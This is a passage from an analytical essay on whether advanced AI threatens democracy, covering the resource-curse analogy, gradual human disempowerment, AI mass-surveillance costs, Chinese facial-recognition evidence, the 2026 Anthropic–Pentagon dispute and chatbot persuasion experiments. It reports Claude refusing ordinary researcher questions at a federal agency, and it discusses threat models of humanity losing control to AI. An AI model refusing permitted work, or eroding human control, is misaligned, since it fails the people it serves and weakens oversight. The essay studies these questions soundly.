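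The "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive, caused by AI instead of oil. In Drago and Laine's account, companies automate junior jobs first and then more senior ones, wages bring in less tax revenue, and the state comes to rely on taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Some parents would still want human teachers for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that this demand wouldn't matter if the state had no economic reason to fund schools. A government could tax AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, but they fear the government would then fall behind in the race with rival states that spent the money on more AI.

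They expect this curse to be worse than the one attributed to oil. Oil states still need some people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. They propose tracking the danger by watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The measure is useful because anyone can check it, but it would class Norway, one of the best-governed countries in the world, as well on the way to the curse.

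Their longer historical case draws on a theory by McInnes and colleagues that states must adopt whatever social structure helps them compete. Bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age states could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors, who dominated. Iron let rulers arm many more people, and power spread. Industrial states likewise competed well by educating people and letting them work and invent freely. If AI is more like bronze than iron, a state that neglected its people might outcompete one that served them, and even a well-meaning government would feel pressure to neglect its people too.

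*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use while voters still have leverage, before governments lose the incentive to help people who have no work. But a government that relied on this tax would have the kind of revenue that theorists of the rentier state blame for governments neglecting their citizens. It would matter who received the money. Alaska has paid part of its oil wealth directly to residents since 1982, and politicians who try to cut the payment must answer to the residents who receive it.

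The paper also wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries that provide their citizens with extensive public services. The differences among oil states are one of the main difficulties for the analogy.

### What oil has done to politics

In an influential 2001 article, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also afford stronger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without creating the educated, urban workforce that has often pressed for democracy elsewhere.

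The results for welfare vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar resource income per person, slightly over $8,000, between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy people off with public services, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power.

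Oman fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well. Omanis received hospitals because they were a threat to the regime, but they gained no control of the government. Drago and Laine doubt that an autocracy with advanced AI would concede even the hospitals, because it could detect most plots and put down an uprising with drones.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the political resource curse in 2011. They argued that comparing oil states with other states can mislead, since a badly run autocracy may depend on oil because it never developed anything else. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

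Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking only at the long run hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took over the industry, and after that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. If this is right, a government becomes a rentier only when it receives the money. An AI company that paid little tax would not end the state's dependence on its citizens, though it might make the state dependent on the company. A country that imported its AI could be even worse off, since it would lose taxes on wages without gaining taxes on the providers.

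Resource money can even make democracy easier for the elite to accept. Thad Dunning has argued that oil reassured the rich in Venezuela for decades, because a government with oil revenue needed to tax them less. In the example above, oil revenue would reduce the 20 that the elite would lose by sharing power. Taxes on AI could do the same if the proceeds went to the majority and the elite kept its other wealth.

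Existing institutions seem to matter most. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials and an independent press before it found oil. When Drago and Laine wrote, its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person.

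That is encouraging for established democracies that expect a windfall from AI, and Norway is good evidence that a democracy can manage a fortune responsibly. But Norwegians still go to work, including in the army and the ministries, and roughly 70 per cent of their government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. No oil state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so neither side of the resource-curse debate has an example of what Drago and Laine fear.

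### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that all of humanity, including the elite, could lose its influence without a coup or a rebellion by AI. People control large social systems partly by deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they cannot function without human work, and this second kind of control weakens as AI takes over that work.

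The paper describes this change in three systems. In the economy, people lose wages and then control over what is produced. In culture, AI writes more of the news, entertainment and conversation that form people's opinions. Until now, ways of life that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, but AI could keep producing and spreading harmful ideas however badly people fared. In the state, AI replaces taxpayers, officials and security forces, and laws may become too complicated for people to follow without AI.

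Each step in automation makes the next one easier. A company that automates its work earns more and can spend more on lobbying and on media that present human supervision as slow and wasteful. Once voters accept that view, a ministry has less trouble replacing its own staff, and the rules it writes with AI advice may favour further automation. Everyone involved might have a sensible reason, since an agency that insisted on human decisions would be slower and make more mistakes than other agencies, and its minister would have to explain why. Remedies can add to the problem too. Replacing lost wages with benefits, for example, makes people dependent on a government that is ceasing to need them.

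Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible. It might not feel like a disaster at first, since people could be richer than ever while having less and less say. *Gradual Disempowerment* is less specific about how a particular decision would go against everyone's interests, and one reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper wished for more concrete cases like the rentier states.

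The fullest published reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He agrees that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work had no value. But he expects a small number of people to end up with power, and doubts that all humans would lose it. He argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and if AI systems earn money, humans can tax it. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response.

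Davidson's reply assumes alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want. On that assumption, he guesses that all humans losing power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The disagreement matters a great deal for the future of humanity but very little for democracy, because citizens without influence are no better represented if a few dozen other people still have some.

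Davidson also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, so much of the work can wait until the problem is easier to understand. This is the weakest part of his reply, because in his own account citizens lose leverage as the process advances, and the people best able to respond later would be the few who had gained from it.

People can hold formal authority without real power, which counts against his confidence in presidents and chief executives. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, points to English history. The aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads.

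The aristocracy is a better example than the monarchy of a group losing power gradually and unnoticed. Landowners kept their estates and titles while new industry made both matter less. Kings lost power in open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and its leaders helped drive out James II in 1688. They could do so because they had money and soldiers behind them, which supports the idea that power follows what people can withhold.

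Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. They depict "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", whereas industrialisation provoked machine-breaking, trade unions and revolutionary parties. Many of the people AI displaces are skilled professionals, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's tradition of social protection could soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party could control both the technology and the public's understanding of it. He therefore finds a uniform, worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

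He is surely right that the process would not be smooth. His historical cases are less reassuring about the outcome, because the machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and the unions that later succeeded could withhold their labour. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI-enhanced security forces could suppress a revolt. If so, opposition would be most likely to succeed early, while governments still relied on the people who might oppose them.

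### Can rights outlast their original cause?

Institutions often survive the conditions that produced them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

Pensioners are a better test of whether governments answer to people they don't need. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet governments spend enormous sums on them and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits, because they vote in large numbers. Voting evidently gives people some power even when the state doesn't need them. But pensioners live among people the state does need, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how secure pensions would be if the state no longer needed any voters as workers or soldiers.

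A constitution protects voters because officials expect one another to obey it. A president who wants to ignore a court ruling has to find people who will carry out the order, and each of them must consider whether the others will go along, which software would not have to do. Ball takes his warning from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that "parchment barriers" would restrain power and wanted rival institutions to check one another. AI could replace the clerks and soldiers who might refuse, but Congress, the courts and the states would still have their own reasons to resist a president. They would need some way to make the government's machines comply.

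Property might replace wages as a source of independence. At present it would give most Americans little protection, since the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Wider ownership would help, but owners depend on the state to enforce their claims. A person who lives entirely on shares would have nothing to fall back on if a government confiscated them, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

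Democratic norms are already under strain. Huq and Ginsburg (2019) distinguish the rapid collapse of a democracy from a slow erosion of competitive elections, free political speech and association, and the rule of law. Over the previous quarter-century, the risk of collapse had fallen worldwide while the risk of erosion had risen sharply, and they saw a clear danger of erosion in the United States. Slow erosion also gives voters no obvious moment to resist. The risk of erosion rose while governments still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so needing people has evidently not been enough to keep governments democratic. It would be surprising if the remaining safeguards did better without that need.

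### The narrow corridor

Freedom can survive under a strong state if its citizens are strong too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) takes this idea from Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). The corridor lies between the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to control. Liberty survives there only while the state and society grow stronger together, since each keeps trying to outgrow the other.

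Bullock and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. AGI could make society more "legible", the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how far officials can see and measure what they govern. A state that could follow everyone's behaviour in real time would move towards despotism. But if companies, movements or criminal groups had comparable AI, they might become better organised than the government and stop obeying it. The intelligence curse leaves out this second danger, in which a state too weak to tax an AI provider could not pay a basic income even if its leaders wanted to.

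They also take seriously the possibility that AI could strengthen citizens. Factory work once brought many people together and made their protests hard to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. AI agents might make organising easier by gathering information for thousands of people and negotiating on their behalf. A member of parliament speaks for tens of thousands of constituents but hears from only a few, and AI could improve representation by collecting everyone's views in detail between elections.

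One experiment offers some support for this. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that an AI mediator could write consensus statements for small groups who disagreed about British political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups' views moved closer together. However, the participants were not deciding anything, and a government can ignore a consensus even after welcoming it.

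Legislatures could gain more. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has since had fewer experts of its own to question what agencies and companies tell it. AI analysts could read every contract and budget line for a small committee that could never hire enough staff to do so. But if a ministry had the same tools and its own confidential files, the committee might know far more than before and still know less than the ministry.

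Governments are also slow to use the AI they already have, which may leave time to prepare. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI flagged fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

Better information and easier organising would not by themselves give citizens anything to withhold that the government needs. Ball wants individuals to have broad access to AI, and he wants every high-stakes action by an AI system to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. He does not want power spread as widely as possible, because some uses of AI could harm millions. His principles do not yet include a way to enforce them against a government or OpenAI, and he acknowledges that his team has more questions than answers.

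One approach is to deliberately make the government depend on the legislature, as England did after 1689. The Crown could not keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament passed the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep asking for its renewal. A legislature could authorise the government's most powerful AI systems on the same terms. The systems would have to stop working when the authority lapsed, and the people able to switch them off would have to answer to the legislature, not the executive.

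## Does AI make surveillance and repression easier?

To suppress its opponents, a government has to find them, and that used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and had at least 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Its officers opened letters, tapped telephones and collected far more than they could read. Computers later made records easier to collect, but somebody still had to read an email to understand it. Keyword searches help only a little, because they miss slang, irony and anyone who avoids the obvious words.

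Surveillance used to be so expensive that people had some protection even where the law gave them none. Police concentrated on a few suspects because they couldn't afford to watch everyone. Language models weaken this protection because they can summarise ordinary conversation, and guess whether the speaker is angry with the government, cheaply enough that a state could monitor its whole population.

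### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Suppose a government reads 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) a day from each of 330 million people, about the population of the United States. That comes to 3.3 trillion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, the reading costs $330,000 a day, or about $120 million a year.

A person who reads 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each citizen. The government would have to employ more than 20 million readers working eight hours a day, and at $50,000 each, their wages would total about $1 trillion a year. On these assumptions, human readers would cost more than 8,000 times as much as the model.

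The assumed price is realistic. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, a small model, in August 2025 at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. At those rates, reading everything and writing a 200-token note on each person every day would cost about $70 million a year. A small model would make many mistakes. Using the full GPT-5, which cost $1.25 per million input tokens, would raise the cost of reading to about $1.5 billion, or 2 per cent of the $76.5 billion that Congress gave the main American intelligence budget in 2024. A government could also have the small model read everything and send only suspicious passages to the better one.

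A rich country would have enough computing capacity for the task. It would require processing about 100 trillion tokens a month, and Google said in mid-2025 that it was processing more than 980 trillion a month.

But the estimate covers only reading the messages. The government would first have to obtain them, some from foreign companies or encrypted services, then store them, transcribe speech and work out which accounts belong to whom. It would also need investigators to follow up on what the model found, and they could easily cost more than the model.

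Mass reading works much better for finding dissenters than for finding terrorists. Terrorists are so rare that nearly everyone flagged would be innocent, and it would take follow-up to identify the real plotters. Suppose one person in 100,000 is planning an attack in a country of 330 million, and the model classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else correctly. It would flag nearly all of the 3,300 plotters, but also about 3.3 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. If the government were instead looking for its critics, and they made up a tenth of the population, about 92 per cent of the same model's flags would be right.

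### Cameras, databases and police robots

Facial recognition lets a government follow people through public places without assigning an officer to each one. In 2019 Moscow police used it to trace Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a life-size cardboard figure of a protester on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia had left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs.

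Facial recognition also makes mistakes. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched blurry shop footage to his driving-licence photo. A 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based only on a facial-recognition match.

Linked databases may be more powerful than any single camera. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used to consult a central system combining identity records, checkpoints, phone data and household information. The system flagged people for officers to investigate if they used unusual amounts of electricity or their phones had gone offline. Much of it ran on simple rules, so a government doesn't need frontier AI to do this. A language model could let such a system also use files that simple rules can't interpret, such as interview notes.

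Predicting crime has a poorer record. Chicago's police kept a list that scored residents on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. RAND researchers evaluated an early version in 2016 and found that people on the list were as likely to become victims as similar people not on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. A prediction can thus bring people more police attention without improving public safety. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

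Repression also requires people who will use force. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government sent other units, but many such refusals might have stopped the crackdown. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders, and they would matter even more in a coup. Police robots today mostly have human operators. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let the police use such robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after public protests.

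### Evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough test of whether AI helps an autocracy keep control. The researchers collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats. They also identified 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI and checked them against nearly three million government contracts. The companies had signed about 28,000 of these contracts with police and other security agencies.

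They first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time and accounted for national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), purchases by security agencies rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A growing city might have more protests and also buy more software, so they repeated the analysis using only the part of unrest that could be predicted from local weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no other obvious effect on whether police buy software. The effect of unrest in this analysis was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

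Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people repression requires.

It is harder to show that the technology reduces unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather suited to protest raised unrest in places with more and less AI. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have this effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

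The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads police to buy AI. In two of the four main versions of the test, the result is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Unlike the weather, the police's earlier purchases were not random, and places that bought facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways. The result also concerns only unrest that depends on the weather, so it doesn't mean that facial recognition prevents a quarter of all protests. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

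Their other main finding is that repression can help an AI industry grow. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a 49 per cent increase, and many of these were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Many economists expect autocracy to stifle innovation because a ruler can seize what a successful company earns. In facial recognition, the Chinese state's demand for control seems to have outweighed that risk.

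China's surveillance system has not prevented all large protests. In November 2022 people in many cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks. Police later traced some of the participants, apparently using phone data. Surveillance may be more useful for punishing protesters afterwards than for stopping a crowd that has already formed.

### People who censor themselves

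Surveillance can silence people whom the police never contact, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations, and found that it fell by about 20 per cent. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so the people who stayed away were presumably avoiding suspicion rather than punishment. But Penney had no comparison group of readers who hadn't heard the news, and interest in terrorism may have been falling anyway.

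Experiments avoid that problem but tend to be small and artificial. Elizabeth Stoycheff asked 255 Americans whether they would discuss an American air strike online, after reminding some of them about government monitoring. Those who thought such monitoring was justified became less willing to speak when they believed others disagreed with them. Her study measured what people said they would do, and most of them risked nothing.

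In 2025, the US government tried to deport several foreign academics for pro-Palestinian activism. Some foreign academics testified in court that they had given up protests or withdrawn writing out of fear. Judge William Young ruled in September that officials had violated the First Amendment. The academics feared deportation, but AI could add to that fear by making officials more likely to notice an obscure post. Axios had reported in March that the State Department was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts.

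International measures show internet freedom declining but provide little evidence of AI's part in the decline. In *Freedom on the Net 2025*, the American organisation Freedom House reported that internet freedom had fallen worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row, with declines in 28 of 72 countries and gains in 17. The decline began more than a decade before ChatGPT. In 2023 Freedom House found laws in more than 20 countries that required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove forbidden speech. Machine learning makes censorship faster, but it is not the reason those governments wanted to censor.

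### Surveillance in the United States

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records covered who called whom and for how long, but not what they said. After Snowden exposed the programme, a federal privacy board could not find one case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress replaced it with a narrower programme. Over four years, that programme cost about $100 million and gave the FBI new information only twice. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

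Officials can now buy much of the data they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past movements from a phone company. Agencies have since bought similar location data from brokers, who get it from phone apps. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant for these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei (2026) argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI makes this gap in the law far more serious. Records of a person's movements, browsing and acquaintances may each reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population.

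Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already combines several kinds of data. In 2025 it agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE agents also carry a phone app that compares the faces of people in the street with government photographs. Those photographs include American citizens. The app is designed to find foreigners, but agents can end up scanning citizens too, because it has to scan a face before it can identify the person.

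Surveillance of migrants can spread to people who object to it. *This Week in Palantalk*, Banner and Backbone's newsletter about Palantir, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has sued over grand jury subpoenas aimed at anonymous critics of ICE. The newsletter also reports that an executive order requires federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information. This could make companies that build surveillance systems more reluctant to help legislators investigate them.

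### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the U.S. government and Anthropic fought openly over who decides how the state may use AI. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The contracts had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

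On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two courts six days later.

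Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, and would object even if the technology worked perfectly.

The government argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this position on democratic grounds, because officials answer to the president and the public and a vendor does not. It adds that a company's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is dangerous even if the company means no harm. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate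 Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was about who has the authority to decide, not about any planned operation.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government, and had denied the company a chance to respond before it acted. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a threat. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it.

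On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority treated the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

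The two results are compatible because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a hostile motive, and that the majority in Washington held that the other law does not. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required a hostile motive. The majority also relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin discusses what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

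Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, and the ban on Claude still stood for Pentagon work, though it does not cover the rest of the federal government.

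Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. A victory for Anthropic would not provide much protection either. Lin found that the company could not technically enforce its restrictions on the military's version of Claude or directly see how the department used it. The government is right that it is odd to rely on a private company to protect civil liberties. But allowing "any lawful use" protects citizens only as far as the law does, and the law lets agencies buy citizens' location records without a warrant. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting large-scale AI surveillance of Americans, regardless of who supplies the model.

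### What the race adds

Competition protects customers from an overly powerful AI provider, but it also makes it easier for a government to reject a company's limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. A monopolist could have held out longer. Other vendors may keep some limits, though. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's terms are as strict as Anthropic's were, the Pentagon can't have objected only to Anthropic's restrictions. But OpenAI's terms may be looser in ways that don't appear in a public summary.

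Google is the clearest case of a provider citing the AI race when it dropped a limit. In February 2025, it withdrew its promise not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms, along with the pledge on weapons it had made after the Project Maven protests. In its announcement, Google referred to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. It also had a commercial interest in defence contracts, which other companies were already winning.

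National-security urgency has also influenced the courts, though in Anthropic's case it came from a war, not the AI race. When the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it emphasised that the country was in an active military conflict. The race can also be used to argue for restraint. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former security officials told the court that punishing Anthropic would discourage safeguards and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

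Countries that compete for influence also compete to sell their tools. In a separate paper, Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no such pattern for American exports, though American companies do sell powerful systems abroad. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Palantir's Maven, which helps armies analyse battlefields and identify targets. Poland will keep the servers and data, but Banner and Backbone notes that it will still depend on Palantir for the software. Maven is a military system and Poland is a democracy bordering a country at war, so the sale is hardly an export of repression. The international trade in these tools began well before the race to AGI and would probably continue without it.

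### What has held surveillance back

Courts and legislatures have repeatedly limited surveillance, but slowly. The NSA collected phone records in bulk for almost 14 years before Congress stopped it. An agency's own rules can limit surveillance faster. The FBI is allowed to search messages that the NSA collects from foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans. By the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans' information fell from about three million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024 after it tightened its procedures, though a later director could loosen them.

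Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned databases of faces built by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, and AI that uses only a personality profile to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. But the Act does not cover national security, where the most secret surveillance takes place.

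Encryption makes it harder for a state to read everyone's messages, and cheaper AI can't fully offset that. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode a message, so the state would have to break into phones one by one or force companies to weaken their products. Governments do try to force companies. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest protection for stored data from British users after a secret government order. Encryption still leaves a lot exposed, including public posts, purchases, location and usually who contacted whom.

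Democracies have adopted AI surveillance without turning into autocracies, so buying the technology is not enough to end democracy. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found it in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. His count includes traffic cameras as well as systems that track dissidents, so it is weak evidence of how governments use the technology. Independent courts, opposition parties and a free press seem to matter more to a democracy's survival than the equipment does.

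Those institutions can fail after a government has built the system. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an efficient population register that recorded each person's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the register to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews did not survive the war. In 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records.

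## Does AI help demagogues win and keep office?

A leader whom voters keep re-electing has less need for surveillance and force. AI might help a demagogue become that popular by persuading voters directly. It might also take away people's jobs or status, and leave them angry enough to support someone who promises to punish those they blame. The race to AGI gives politicians a foreign rival to warn about and an excuse to treat courts and regulators as obstacles.

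Most of this could help any politician. A chatbot that argues well for a demagogue can argue just as well for her opponent, so AI endangers democracy in this way only if demagogues gain more from it than other politicians do.

### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

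Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many commentators had feared most, added less than one point. Model size also mattered less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. A demagogue could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without help from the winner of the AGI race.

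*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues that tested support for candidates instead of issues. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in 2025 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the US because Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before. About one in 25 American participants said they had changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in ten in the other two countries, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies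 Find*. A third of the American effect remained after a month.

AI can also persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

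Speed seems to explain most of this advantage. The AI answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage may therefore be much smaller in speeches or door-to-door canvassing.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

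### Why the effects shrink in a campaign

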